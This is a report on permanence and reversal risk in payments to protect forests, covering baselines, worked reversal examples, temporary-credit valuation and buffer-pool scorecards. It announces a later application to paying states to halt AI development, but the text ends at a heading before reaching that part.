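# Permanence, reversal risk and buffer pools in payments for standing forest, and what they imply for paying states to halt AI development

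## What a forest reversal is and when it undoes a payment

Forests hold carbon in their trees and soils, and clearing or burning them releases it as carbon dioxide. Governments, development banks and companies therefore pay landowners, provinces and countries to clear less. Many of these schemes are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation.

A forest that stood for ten years because of a payment may burn in the eleventh, or its owner may fell it once the money stops. People who design such payments call this later loss a reversal. Permanence means that the benefit lasts, in practice for a period the programme sets, such as 40 or 100 years. A state paid to halt AI development could similarly start again with the chips, models and trained staff it had kept. This report begins with forests because they have a record of money paid and carbon lost, while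 the AI case rests mostly on reasoning.

### How the payment works

A programme first sets a reference level, or baseline, which is the amount of emissions it assumes would have occurred without the payment. It then measures the forest's actual emissions. If the reference level is 1,000,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and measured emissions are 800,000, the programme can issue 200,000 credits, one for each tonne, less any it holds back against later losses. The recipient sells the credits, or a donor pays an agreed sum per tonne.

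The area may be one property or a whole jurisdiction. In a jurisdictional programme, the accounts cover an entire country, state or province, so the fate of any single forest matters less. Dutschke and Angelsen's *How do we ensure permanence and assign liability?* (2008) frames the question as whether the country as a whole stays below its reference level. ART-TREES, a widely used standard for such programmes, fixes the baseline for five years at a time. The next baseline can never exceed the jurisdiction's emissions in the previous period, according to *Options for addressing the risk of non-permanence for land-based mitigation* (2024), a report from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). ART-TREES also credits carbon that growing trees take up, but only if emissions from deforestation and degradation fall below the crediting level in the same year, according to *Board Observations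 REDD Removals* (2026) from ICVCM, a body that assesses carbon-credit standards.

Nobody can observe a reference level, because it describes something that did not happen. Programmes measure reversals against the same reference level, so reversals are subject to the same uncertainty.

### Two ways to measure a reversal

The UN climate convention, UNFCCC, oversees a carbon market under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement. In UNFCCC's *Addressing non-permanence and reversals in mechanism methodologies*, the standard in force there since October 2025, a reversal is a net loss of stored greenhouse gas for which the market has already issued credits. While a project is still earning credits, "net" means relative to the baseline. Write A for the carbon in the actual forest and B for the carbon the forest would have held without the payment. The benefit at any date is A − B, and over one monitoring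 period it changes by

change in benefit = (A at end − A at start) − (B at end − B at start).

A negative result is a reversal of that size, except in the first period, when there are no credits yet to cancel.

Yearly emissions lead to the same figure. A forest's stock falls by whatever it emits, after allowing for regrowth. The first bracket is therefore the actual emissions with a minus sign in front, and the second bracket is the baseline emissions with a minus sign in front. Substituting them gives

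change in benefit = baseline emissions − actual emissions.

The benefit shrinks exactly when the forest emits more than the baseline does. Programmes choose between the two methods on practical grounds. In avoided-deforestation work, they often multiply the area cleared by an emission rate per hectare because this is easier than measuring the carbon in a whole forest. Under either method, a forest can lose carbon every year without a reversal, as long as the loss is no faster than in the baseline.

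### A worked example

FAO illustrates this with an invented forest that starts with 160 tonnes. Without the payment, it would lose 5 tonnes a year until year 30, when only 10 tonnes would remain and clearing would stop because too little forest is left. With the payment, it loses 3 tonnes a year. A wildfire strikes in year 16. The stocks in the table follow from those rates.

| Year | Carbon without the payment (t) | Carbon with the payment (t) | Saved so far (t) |
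|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 15 | 85 | 115 | 30 |
| 16 (fire) | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 48 | 38 |
| 40 | 10 | 18 | 8 |

The project saves 2 tonnes a year for 15 years, or 30 tonnes. In year 16 the forest emits 25 tonnes. The baseline forest would have lost 5 tonnes that year, so the reversal is 20 tonnes and the total saved falls to 10. Over the next 14 years the project saves another 28 tonnes, which brings the total to 38.

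After year 30 the baseline forest has nothing left to lose, while the real forest keeps losing 3 tonnes a year, all of which now count as losses above the baseline. Over ten years this reverses 30 tonnes of the saving, and by year 40 the project's net saving is 8 tonnes, compared with a gross saving of 58.

This slower reversal is easy to overlook because there is no disaster, the rate of clearing has not changed, and the owner is still doing what earned the credits. FAO infers that a project that slows clearing avoids reversal only if clearing stops altogether before it would have stopped in the baseline. The size of the reversal also depends on the assumption that baseline clearing ends in year 30, so a different assumed date would change it even if the same trees were cleared.

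### What can happen when the payments stop

If the payments end at year 15 and no fire has yet occurred, the same forest holds 115 tonnes, compared with 85 in the baseline. The figures below extend FAO's example by simple arithmetic.

After payments end, clearing may return to its old rate of 5 tonnes a year. By year 25 the forest then holds 65 tonnes and the baseline 35, so the earlier saving of 30 tonnes survives. It lasts for good only if something halts the clearing before the forest is gone. At year 30 the baseline stops at 10 tonnes and the real forest has 40. If clearing continues at 5 tonnes a year, the real forest also reaches 10 tonnes in year 36, and the payment has only delayed the loss by six years. Dutschke and Angelsen gave a reason to expect the saving to last in some places. In most of today's developed countries, deforestation sped up, levelled off and gave way to slow regrowth.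 Payments that protect a forest through the period of rapid clearing may leave it standing long afterwards.

Clearing may instead catch up with the baseline. If the owner clears 8 tonnes a year for ten years, the real forest and the baseline forest both hold 35 tonnes in year 25, and the whole saving is gone. This is likely where the payment only postponed clearing that people still wanted to do and could do faster later.

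The forest may also burn. A fire that makes the forest emit 35 tonnes in year 16 cancels the 30 tonnes saved, since the baseline would have lost 5 tonnes that year. Something similar happened in 2021, when a wildfire in southern Oregon burned more than 40,000 hectares enrolled in a project that the timber company Green Diamond had developed to slow logging, under California's carbon market. FAO puts the fire's emissions at about 3.3 million tonnes, against about 1 million tonnes that the project had saved. Only the 1 million tonnes was a reversal, because the baseline forest would also have held the other 2.3 million and would have lost it if the same fire had reached it.

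Covering a larger area gives a programme some protection against fire, because a fire that wipes out all of a small project's emissions savings may only slow a country's savings for a year. Size gives less protection against a general rise in clearing. In Mozambique's Zambézia province, emissions in 2021 and 2022 rose far enough above the reference level to cancel everything the programme had saved.

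If clearing resumes after a payment ends, the money was not necessarily wasted. That depends on how fast clearing resumed and whether it will stop before the forest runs out.

A contract may still treat a return to the old rate as a breach. Once a project's last crediting period is over, UNFCCC stops using the baseline and compares the forest with its own stock on the day crediting ended. In the example that stock is 115 tonnes. With clearing back at 5 tonnes a year, the forest holds 90 tonnes in year 20, and this counts as a reversal of 25 tonnes even though the gap to the baseline is still 30. The owner earned the credits by slowing the loss, but now has to stop it to avoid a reversal. In a draft revision of the standard from July 2026, UNFCCC describes this method as conservative in most instances, meaning that it tends to overstate losses. The method also avoids disputes about what the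 baseline would have been decades later.

### Intentional and unintentional reversals

Programmes also classify losses by cause. An intentional reversal is one the recipient chose or could have prevented, such as logging or selling the land for building. Fire, drought and disease cause unintentional reversals. The UNFCCC instead calls reversals avoidable or unavoidable, depending on whether the project's participants had influence or control over the cause.

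Who covers the loss depends on whether the reversal was intentional. Fires strike more or less at random, so many forests can insure one another through a buffer pool, a shared reserve of unsold credits from which the programme cancels some when a forest burns. If the pool also covered deliberate logging, an owner could keep the payment, profit from the timber and leave the other members to cover the loss. FAO calls such losses effectively uninsurable, and most programmes require the recipient of the payment to replace the credits. Some governments have written this distinction into law. Under Washington State's administrative code (*WAC 173-446-570*), the ecology department retires one credit from a forest buffer account for each tonne lost in an unintentional reversal, and separate requirements apply to intentional ones.

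Classifying real reversals as avoidable or unavoidable is harder than the labels suggest, because human and natural causes can each fall into either category. In its 2026 draft, UNFCCC counts harvesting, neglect, insolvency and a missing monitoring report as avoidable. It counts war as unavoidable, along with illegal clearing by outsiders whom the participants have no legal means of controlling. Any cause not named in the project's own risk assessment counts as avoidable unless the participants can justify treating it otherwise.

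The list of unavoidable reversals includes those caused by changes in policy or law that prevent participants from carrying out their plans to reduce risk. This is a fair excuse for a landowner, but it would be a strange one for a government, which makes the laws and may itself receive the money. The standard applies only to projects so far, so the UNFCCC has not had to decide whether a government could use this excuse under that standard.

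### Why the buyer's use of the credit matters

Suppose a power company buys the 30 credits from year 15 and uses them to emit 30 tonnes that it would otherwise have had to cut. While the forest stands, the carbon kept in it offsets these emissions. If clearing later catches up, the forest's 30 tonnes are emitted too, leaving 30 tonnes more in the atmosphere than if nobody had paid.

A donor might instead pay for the same 30 tonnes and claim nothing in return. If clearing catches up, the atmosphere ends up with as much carbon as it would have had without the payment. The donor loses the lasting benefit it hoped for, and perhaps the chance to spend the money better, but the payment has added no emissions.

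The offset case is worse because, as FAO points out, the Paris Agreement's limit on warming translates into a fixed budget of total carbon dioxide, regardless of how quickly the emissions arrive. Exchanging a lasting emission for a temporary saving therefore exceeds the budget unless someone makes up the difference later. On this basis, Dutschke and Angelsen separated risk management from commercial liability. Somebody has to manage the risk of losing the forest whether or not credits exist. Once credits are for sale, a named party must also be liable for replacing what is lost.

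### Why fossil fuel savings count as permanent

A wind farm that displaces coal also leaves carbon in the ground that someone could later extract and burn, so in principle that saving is reversible too. The UNFCCC nevertheless treats projects that cut fossil fuel burning, such as renewable energy and efficiency measures, as having no reversal risk.

FAO explains why the emissions a wind farm avoids are usually treated as permanent savings. Fire and drought do not release carbon from coal seams on any significant scale. More importantly, the wind farm meets the demand for electricity that coal would have met, so no backlog of unburned coal builds up to be burned later. If the wind farm closes after ten years, the power station goes back to burning coal at its old rate, like the forest owner who returns to clearing 5 tonnes a year, and the ten years of savings stand.

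Paying the owner of an oil field to keep it shut, by contrast, restricts supply but leaves demand for oil unchanged. The owner can later reopen the field and extract the same oil they were paid to leave in the ground. Even production at the old rate would eventually empty the field, just as clearing at the old rate still brings the example forest down to 10 tonnes, six years late. FAO therefore treats such payments as usually subject to reversal.

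A serious objection to this distinction is that fossil fuels are finite and will probably all end up in the atmosphere eventually, as Dutschke and Angelsen argued. The wind farm, like the forest, would then only have delayed emissions. FAO accepts that every fossil saving is reversed if the world eventually burns everything, but replies that meeting the Paris goals requires the world to abandon fossil fuels long before they run out. The permanence of a wind farm's savings therefore depends partly on a forecast about policy, though a far less demanding one than a promise that a particular forest will stand for a century.

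Many forest payments resemble the closed oil field in that they hold back supply. Guards can keep illegal loggers out of a reserve, for example, but the loggers may return when the guards leave. FAO judges that a programme has better prospects if it helps farmers earn a living without clearing more land, because this reduces their reason to clear. FAO adds that doing so is often difficult, and for a small project it may be impossible.

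## Deciding what temporary protection is worth

A payer that cannot remove the reasons for clearing forest has to decide what to buy. It can buy permanent credits, which somebody must replace if the carbon behind them escapes. It can also buy credits that expire, or pay for each year that a tonne of carbon stays in the forest. Most programmes sell permanent credits, although they enforce replacement only for a set period. The other two options do not require a forest to stand forever, but the buyer must work out what a few decades of storage are worth.

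### Credits that expire

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let richer countries meet part of their emissions targets with credits from projects in developing countries. According to FAO, it is the only programme that has put expiry dates on forest credits. One type lasted five or eight years, in line with the Protocol's target periods, and another lasted 30. When a credit expired, the buyer had to replace it, in some cases with a newly issued temporary credit at first, but eventually with a permanent one. The buyer therefore carried the risk of a reversal, rather than the forest owner.

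An expiring credit lets its buyer put off buying a permanent one, so it is worth at most what the buyer saves by waiting. Suppose a permanent credit costs $50 today and the buyer expects to pay $80 for one in 20 years. At 5% interest, the buyer must set aside about $30 now to have $80 then, so a 20-year credit is worth at most about $20. At an expected price of $133, the buyer must set aside about $50 now, and the 20-year credit is worth nothing.

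FAO reports that few buyer countries wanted these credits, and companies had little reason to buy them because they could not use them to comply with the European Union's emissions trading scheme. Tree-planting projects make up less than 1% of the CDM's registered activities.

In theory, expiry is cautious, because somebody must eventually replace every tonne whether or not the forest survives. It also pays owners to keep carbon stored without requiring them to make a commitment that lasts beyond their lifetimes. But it works only if the buyer stays solvent and an institution can still demand replacement decades later. The Kyoto Protocol's second target period ended in 2020 and governments never agreed on a third, so nobody will now enforce replacement under it.

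### Issuing fewer credits

A programme can instead allow for losses at the start by issuing fewer credits than the tonnes it measures. If it expects a quarter of the carbon to escape, it issues 75 credits for 100 tonnes. The other 25 are never issued, whereas a buffer pool would hold them in reserve. Australia's Emissions Reduction Fund, France's Label Bas-Carbone and Alberta's offset programme have all used these deductions.

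A deduction is simple to run because nobody has to watch the forest afterwards or pursue an owner for replacement credits. But an owner who has sold the 75 credits loses nothing by clearing the land, and if all the carbon escapes, none of those credits is backed by stored carbon. FAO therefore considers deductions unsuitable for intentional reversals. They fit better where the recipient has no control over the carbon and monitoring is impractical, such as a project that hands out efficient cookstoves so that households burn less wood from surrounding forests. Even there, the programme has to estimate the loss correctly in advance because it will not check later.

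### Paying for years of storage

Tonne-year accounting gives credit according to how long carbon stays stored. A tonne-year is one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere for one year. The programme picks a period to treat as permanent, usually 100 years, and issues each credit in fractions over that period. In the simplest version, a stored tonne earns one hundredth of a credit a year, so a tonne stored for 40 years earns 0.40 of a credit. If the forest then burns, the programme stops issuing credits, but nobody has to replace the earlier ones.

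The Climate Action Reserve, a North American crediting programme, uses a variant in some of its methods. An owner who commits to 30 years of storage receives 0.3 credits per tonne immediately and must compensate for any reversal within those 30 years. The owner can earn more credits by extending the commitment.

The 100-year period and the choice of what to count are both conventions. In *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions*, Groom and Venmans (2024) compared several methods for valuing a tonne stored for 50 years. Dividing the 50 years by 100 values it at 50% of a permanent tonne. A method that tracks how much carbon dioxide remains in the air after oceans and plants have absorbed some gives 42%. Another that counts the heat trapped gives 59%, and an older calculation gives over 90%.

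The economists Groom and Venmans object that all these methods ignore what happens after year 100. Many of the methods also value storage in years 51 to 100 as highly as storage in the first 50 years, which leaves a payer no reason to act early.

### Deriving the value of a delay

The economic alternative starts from the social cost of carbon, D, which is the total future damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today, expressed in today's money. Keeping a tonne out of the atmosphere permanently is worth D.

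Now suppose the tonne escapes after T years. If damage per tonne grows at a rate g each year, the release does damage of D(1 + g)^T at that date. To express this in today's money, divide by (1 + r)^T, where r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the calculation marks down future costs and benefits. The value of the storage is what the payer gained at the start minus what the release costs:

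value of storing a tonne for T years = D − D × ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T.

Dividing by D gives the share of a permanent tonne that the temporary one is worth:

share = 1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T.

If D is $100, g is 2%, r is 3% and T is 40, a release in 40 years does about $221 of damage, which is worth $68 today. The delay therefore saves $32, so a temporary tonne is worth 0.32 of a permanent one, and it takes about three temporary tonnes to match one permanent tonne. A payer should prefer the temporary tonne only if it costs less than 32% as much.

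The table keeps g at 2% and varies the other two numbers. The last column shows the simple tonne-year method over 100 years.

| Years stored | r = 2.5% | r = 3% | r = 4% | r = 5% | Tonne-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The value of temporary storage depends almost entirely on the gap between r and g. With r at 4% and g at 3%, 40 years of storage is again worth 0.32, because the gap is still one percentage point. Halving the gap to half a point cuts the value to 0.18, so it takes between five and six temporary tonnes to match one permanent tonne. People who agree about the forest and the climate can therefore disagree widely about how many temporary tonnes equal a permanent one.

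When g equals r, the share falls to zero. Groom and Venmans argue that this cannot happen as long as D is finite. A tonne emitted next year does the same harm as a tonne emitted today, except that it causes no damage this year. Delaying the emission by a year therefore avoids some damage, so damage per tonne must grow more slowly than the discount rate.

### Estimates for real projects

Groom and Venmans (2022) put numbers into a version of this formula in a preprint, *The social value of offsets*. They used a discount rate of 3.2% and economic growth of 2%, and assumed that damage rises with the square of the temperature. If warming reaches 1.8°C in 2100, a tonne stored without risk is worth 24% of a permanent one after 25 years, 44% after 50 and 70% after 100. If warming reaches 3.1°C, the 50-year figure falls to 34%, because the carbon returns to a hotter world where each tonne does more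 harm. But 50 years of storage is worth slightly more in dollars in the hotter world, about $55 a tonne compared with $48, because a permanent tonne is worth more there.

Risk lowers these shares further. A yearly chance of losing the forest works much like an addition to the discount rate on the project's benefits. With a 0.5% yearly chance that the project fails or stops making a difference, the 50-year figure drops from 44% to 40%. Groom and Venmans based their rule of thumb, that 2.5 tonnes stored for 50 years equal one permanent tonne, on the 40% figure. In their 2024 paper, a 1.4% yearly risk lowers the 50-year figure to 31%, and with a 6% risk even a project with no end date is worth only 14%.

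The preprint applies the same calculation to a company that emits a tonne now and promises to remove it permanently in 50 years. The company would pay 40% of the carbon price for the delay. The figure is 33% in a University of Exeter news release on the published version, *Researchers calculate economic value of temporary carbon reduction* (2023), and 44% in the 2024 paper.

Balmford, Keshav and colleagues (2023), in *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits*, replaced the fixed release date with a deliberately gloomy forecast of when the carbon would escape. They tried it on three invented 40-year projects, each assessed after ten years:

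- a scheme to slow deforestation, where clearing returns to the baseline rate when the project ends;
- a timber plantation that loses 1% of its carbon a year to disease and half the remainder at harvest, with the wood products lasting another 40 years;
- a restored woodland with a 2% chance each year of being lost entirely.

At a 3% discount rate, a tonne from these projects was worth between 0.26 and 0.39 of a permanent one. After adjusting market prices for this lower value and for exaggerated claims about what projects achieve, Balmford and colleagues estimated that the equivalent of a permanent tonne costs $80 to $160. They put the average price of storing a tonne of carbon underground at $140, though some sellers charge around $1,000. If less carbon escapes than forecast, the project earns the difference as new credits, which gives the owner a reason to protect carbon it has already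 sold.

These results support buying some temporary storage, but they are less solid than the narrow range suggests. The projects are hypothetical, and the cost rises substantially at discount rates below 2%. Groom and Venmans also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their method. Other ratios have been proposed too, and Watson and Bui (2026), in *Can temporary carbon dioxide removal fix a long-term climate problem*, compared theirs with two alternatives, including a discounted form of tonne-year accounting.

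### Whether temporary storage can offset a fossil emission

Suppose a power company emits one tonne of carbon dioxide and pays for forest that stores three tonnes to stand for 40 years, after which clearing catches up with the baseline. For those 40 years, the atmosphere holds two tonnes less than it would have without the deal. Then the forest's three tonnes are released, leaving the company's tonne as an extra emission whose warming lasts for thousands of years.

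The physical objection to calling the purchase an offset is that, as Carbon Market Watch's *Mortgaging the atmosphere* (2023) argues, storage is not equivalent to a carbon dioxide emission unless it lasts for many thousands of years. FAO argues that tonne-year crediting could let warming pass the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal if this happened far enough in the future for discounting to shrink the cost. In a comment to the UNFCCC that Groom and Venmans quote, critics observed that the Agreement does not limit warming "only for the next 100 years".

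Groom and Venmans accept that temporary storage brings only temporary cooling, which in their own model lasts about as long as the storage and vanishes within a few years of release. But they claim that 40 cooler years have value to the people who live through them. Balmford and colleagues compare this to a health service with a target for the life expectancy of people born after 2050. Treatments that lengthen lives today would not help it meet that target, but few people would call them worthless.

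Under the formula, the three-for-one deal balances because gains to people in the first 40 years offset losses to everyone afterwards. Groom and Venmans defend the discount rate partly by arguing that later generations will probably be richer, so a dollar of damage will hurt them less. Without discounting, the benefits of storing a tonne permanently add up without limit, so any finite period of storage is worth nothing by comparison.

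Temporary storage can also be worth nothing to a government with a fixed carbon budget. If the government seeks only the cheapest way to stay within that budget, the efficient carbon price rises at the discount rate, so a tonne stored now and released before the target date saves nothing, just like the temporary credit whose buyer expected permanent credits to reach $133. Groom and Venmans reply that this method leaves out climate damage and so cannot measure the benefit of delaying it. They add that anyone who cares only about the long run should also be indifferent to methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that mostly disappears from the air within about two decades.

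The methane argument is a good reason to pay for temporary cooling, but it does not justify more fossil emissions in exchange. Groom and Venmans concede that later generations could end up worse off if temporary storage displaces cuts in emissions. This happens when a company buys an offset instead of cutting its own emissions.

Temporary storage can cool the planet as much as permanent storage if a new project starts whenever the last one ends. The CDM required buyers to keep renewing temporary storage or buy something permanent. Groom and Venmans propose 50-year contracts in which the seller stores 2.5 tonnes for each fossil tonne emitted, and neither side owes anything afterwards. The same forest could then earn credits again if payment still made a difference. These contracts are easier to enforce than the CDM's rules, but they leave nobody responsible for the fossil tonne after year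 50.

### Lowering peak warming

Gupton, Kuebbing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Buffer Pools & Beyond* that how long carbon must stay stored depends on the claim the buyer wants to make. Cancelling the long-term warming from fossil fuel requires far longer storage than helping to lower the peak global temperature, for which the carbon must stay stored until the peak has passed. *The Value of Reversible Carbon Storage in a Zero-Emissions World* warns that storing carbon has virtually no long-term benefit if it is released before the peak, and that a sudden release could even make near-term temperatures higher than if nobody had stored it.

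*Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes* (Dickau and Matthews, 2026) tested this in a climate model by adding six patterns of temporary storage to each of eight global emissions scenarios. All the stored carbon returned to the atmosphere by 2100. Storage lowered peak warming in the four scenarios where the world eventually removes more carbon dioxide than it emits and temperatures fall. In the other four, where warming continues past 2100, storage only delayed the rise.

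In 2300, two centuries after the last release, the model's oceans still retained about half of the greatest reduction in temperature and sea-level rise that storage had achieved during this century. Oceans respond slowly, so absorbing less heat during the cooler decades still had an effect. This weakens the claim that temporary storage changes nothing in the long run, although it comes from a single model with idealised storage patterns. Dickau and Matthews also found that storing the same amount permanently had much larger benefits, and they do not regard temporary storage as a lasting offset for fossil emissions.

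The value of a 40-year contract signed in 2026 to a payer therefore depends partly on whether warming has peaked by 2066, which no forest owner can control. FAO adds that temporary storage can help keep the world within its carbon budget only if it comes on top of permanent cuts. One proposal would reward tonne-years with a separate credit that buyers could not exchange for permanent ones. Existing programmes have not adopted it because their markets depend on treating all credits as interchangeable.

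### Matching storage to methane

Temporary carbon storage is better suited to offsetting gases whose warming is also temporary. In *Temporary carbon dioxide removal to offset short-lived climate forcers*, He, Riahi and colleagues (2026) conclude that temporary storage cannot fully offset carbon dioxide but can compensate for methane. By their estimate, offsetting one kilogram of methane takes 498 kilograms of carbon dioxide stored for 20 years, or 101 kilograms stored for 100 years. Both come to roughly 10,000 kilogram-years, so paying by the year of storage has a physical basis when the aim is to offset methane.

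He and colleagues suggest using such credits in farming, where methane and other gases besides carbon dioxide make up most emissions and direct cuts are difficult. Governments would first have to report short-lived and long-lived gases separately, so that nobody could use a 20-year credit to cover emissions from burning coal.

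## Estimating the risk that a forest will be lost

Groom and Venmans had to assume a yearly chance of losing stored carbon in order to value it. A programme that sells permanent credits must estimate the same risk, because it has to decide how many credits to hold back before anybody knows which forests will be lost. The World Bank, ART and the certifier Verra all use scorecards that give points for each source of risk. They add up the points and set aside that percentage of the new credits.

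### The World Bank's scorecard

The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF) pays countries for cutting forest emissions across large areas. Under its *Buffer Guidelines* (2024), the FCPF holds back some credits in case a country has overestimated its results, and others in a buffer pool to cover later losses.

The share of credits that FCPF holds back for uncertainty depends on the margin of error. It is zero if the margin is no more than 15% of the estimated saving, 4% for a margin of up to 30%, 8% for up to 60%, 12% for up to 100%, and 15% beyond that. A country that later improves its measurements can get some of these credits back.

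FCPF then rates four sources of reversal risk as low, medium or high and adds their points to a fixed minimum of 10.

| Source of risk | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lack of lasting support from the people affected | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Weak institutions or poor coordination | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Failure to deal with the underlying causes of clearing | 0 | 3 | 5 |
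| Fire, storms, drought and other natural disturbances | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Set-aside (%) | 10 | 26 | 40 |

Suppose a country emits 1,000,000 tonnes less than its reference level, with a margin of error of 40%. FCPF holds back 8%, or 80,000 credits, for uncertainty. If all four risks are medium, it places 26% of the remaining 920,000, or 239,200 credits, in the buffer pool. The country can sell the other 680,800.

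The country would have 828,000 credits to sell with four low ratings and 552,000 with four high ratings. Lowering only the public support rating from medium to low would let it sell 46,000 more credits, worth $460,000 at an assumed price of $10 each.

Assessors base the ratings on documents and judgement. They rate public support on how well the programme consulted people, shared the money and handled complaints, and use the worst of the three ratings. Once the programme has run for three years, they also consider what it has done. A country may depart from the scoring guidance if it gives reasons, which an independent auditor must assess. The World Bank sets the final percentage after consulting the country.

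Of the 30 points that can vary, 25 concern people and institutions and 5 concern natural disturbances. This weighting suits national programmes, which are less exposed to a single fire, but it makes most of the variable set-aside depend on the risks that are hardest to measure.

### TREES and forests with little past clearing

ART-TREES instead starts a jurisdiction with a set-aside of 25%, which deductions can bring down to 5%. Out of 1,000,000 credits, the jurisdiction could sell 750,000 if the set-aside were 25% and 950,000 if it were 5%.

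The difference between the two scales matters because countries may move from one to the other. In an April filing with the UN's aviation agency, the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (2026) described transferring its programmes to ART by the end of their crediting periods. FCPF's guidelines require a successor pool to set aside at least as high a percentage as the pool it replaces. A country that scored 26% on the FCPF scale could not meet that rule under TREES as written, because TREES requires at most 25%.

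The largest dispute over TREES concerns a 10-point deduction for jurisdictions whose forest emissions vary little from year to year. Jurisdictions with extensive forest and little past clearing, which the standard calls high-forest, low-deforestation jurisdictions, receive it automatically. They pose a problem for any programme that pays for reductions, because they have almost no forest emissions to reduce.

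TREES solves this by raising their reference level. According to ICVCM's *Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+* (2026), the adjustment lets them earn credits each year on slightly less than 0.05% of the carbon in their standing trees. A jurisdiction whose trees hold the equivalent of 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide could therefore earn up to about 1 million extra credits a year. The justification is that clearing is likely to increase. Research cited by ICVCM projects that most such places will lose forest faster between 2020 and 2038 than they did in the past.

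The same jurisdiction thus earns more credits because its forest is in growing danger, yet sets fewer aside because its emissions have been stable. ICVCM objected to this combination. If the threat is real enough to justify the credits, past stability is poor evidence that the forest will survive. In its decision of 30 April, *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026), ICVCM's board asked ART to remove the automatic deduction and create a process for showing that each jurisdiction's contribution is large enough. The jurisdiction must also monitor and compensate for material reversals for 20 years from the start of its first crediting period.

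There are arguments for a lower rate. Keeping people out of an intact forest may be easier than stopping clearing that is already under way, and ICVCM acknowledges that the two tasks may differ. ICVCM had also concluded earlier that the reserves under ordinary TREES crediting were sufficient in practical scenarios. But it saw greater uncertainty about the future of intact forests, which is a reason to hold back more credits until there is better evidence.

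The decision affects many credits. EDF's *Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility of ART TREES HFLD* (2026) counts 58.4 million already issued under this part of TREES, so 10 points would come to about 5.8 million. These credits do not yet have ICVCM's quality label, but airlines can still use them in the international offsetting scheme for aviation.

The April decision applies to version 2.0 of TREES and leaves open what happens to the deduction in version 3.0. ART opened version 3.0 for comment in July 2025 (Carbon Pulse, *ART Secretariat opens TREES 3.0 for public comment, elaborates on HFLD*, 2025) and has since completed it. According to Rainforest Foundation US's *TREES 3.0*, the final text has stronger rules on obtaining communities' consent and sharing the proceeds. Those rules could reduce reversals by giving local people a reason to support the programme, but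 they do not determine how many credits it should hold in reserve.

In its *Inputs to ART TREES 3.0 consultation*, the German research institute Oeko-Institut urged ART to require a minimum period of participation and to base its length on historical deforestation data. It also objected to letting jurisdictions choose a start date up to four years in the past, because they could claim credit for a fall in clearing that had other causes.

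### Verra's scores for individual projects

Verra certifies individual projects, where a single fire or one owner's decision can release most of the stored carbon. Its *AFOLU Non-Permanence Risk Tool* (2023) covers agriculture, forestry and other land use, and assesses internal, external and natural risks of loss over 100 years.

The project developer chooses and documents the scores, and an auditor checks the evidence. The table shows the result for an invented 40-year forest project.

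| Risk | Assumptions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Guards must protect most of the forest from outsiders (+2), but the team has experience of carbon projects (−2) | 0 |
| Finance | The project breaks even after eight years (+2) and has raised half the money it needs until then (+1) | 3 |
| Competing land uses | Another use would be 60% more profitable (+6), but a legal agreement protects the forest while it earns credits (−2) | 4 |
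| Duration | 40 years under a legal agreement, scored as 25 − 40/4 | 15 |
| Land rights and local people | No disputes, no past expropriation, and residents consulted | 0 |
| Politics | Weak governance (+4), but a national climate plan includes the project (−2) | 2 |
| Nature | Fire, pests and storms | 4.2 |
| Total, rounded up | | 29 |

The developer must therefore set aside 29% of the credits. If the total is below 12, the developer must still set aside 12%, and a project that scores above 60 cannot earn credits until it reduces its risks. Each of the three groups also has its own limit. For example, more than 35 points for natural risks disqualifies a project.

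More than half of the example's points come from its duration. Without the legal agreement, 40 years would add 17 points, while a binding agreement for 100 years would add none. Verra scores the length of the commitment in this part, but a long contract can still fail if nobody enforces it.

Verra scores each natural risk by how often it strikes and how much carbon it destroys. The invented project has a fire once every 50 to 100 years that destroys between 25% and 50% of its carbon. This scores 3 points, which firebreaks reduce to 1.5. Pests and storms add 1 point each, bringing the total to 3.5. Verra then multiplies the total by between 1 and 1.4 to allow for climate change. A multiplier of 1.2 gives 4.2 points.

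### How large a set-aside would have to be

A buffer pool covers its losses only if the average share of credits set aside is at least as large as the average share of credited carbon that escapes. Suppose a programme issues 100 credits, keeps 20 in the pool and sells the other 80. If 20 tonnes escape, it cancels the 20 pooled credits, and the remaining 80 tonnes back the 80 it sold. If 30 tonnes escape, the pool runs out and 10 of the sold credits have no carbon backing them. The programme therefore needs to estimate the average loss and hold some extra credits in case losses are worse than average.

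Fire records can supply a rough estimate. Let p be the chance of a fire each year and f the share of the forest's carbon that a fire destroys. The forest loses an average share of p × f each year and keeps the rest, so after T years

expected loss = 1 − (1 − p × f)^T.

The table applies this to a forest where each fire destroys half the carbon, the risk stays constant, and nothing grows back.

| Chance of fire each year | Expected loss over 20 years | Over 40 years | Over 100 years |
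|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 63% |

The right size for the reserve depends heavily on how long the programme guarantees its credits. With a 1% yearly fire risk, a 10% reserve would match the expected loss over 20 years but would cover only about a quarter of the expected loss over a century.

Verra's fire scores look low by this measure. Verra gives 5 points to a forest where a fire strikes on average once every 75 years and destroys 70% of the carbon, but the expected loss over 100 years under the formula is 61%. Regrowth would reduce that loss, but it would have to be very fast to bring it close to 5%. If the project has firebreaks and a record of containing fires, the score can fall to 1.25 points before any adjustment for climate change.

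Points for other risks go into the same pool and could help cover losses from the fire, but using them that way leaves less for the risks they were meant to cover.

Anderegg and colleagues (2025, *Global Change Biology*) reached a similar conclusion about buffer pools more generally, finding that current contributions do not adequately insure forests against carbon losses from disturbances.

### Measured risks in US forests

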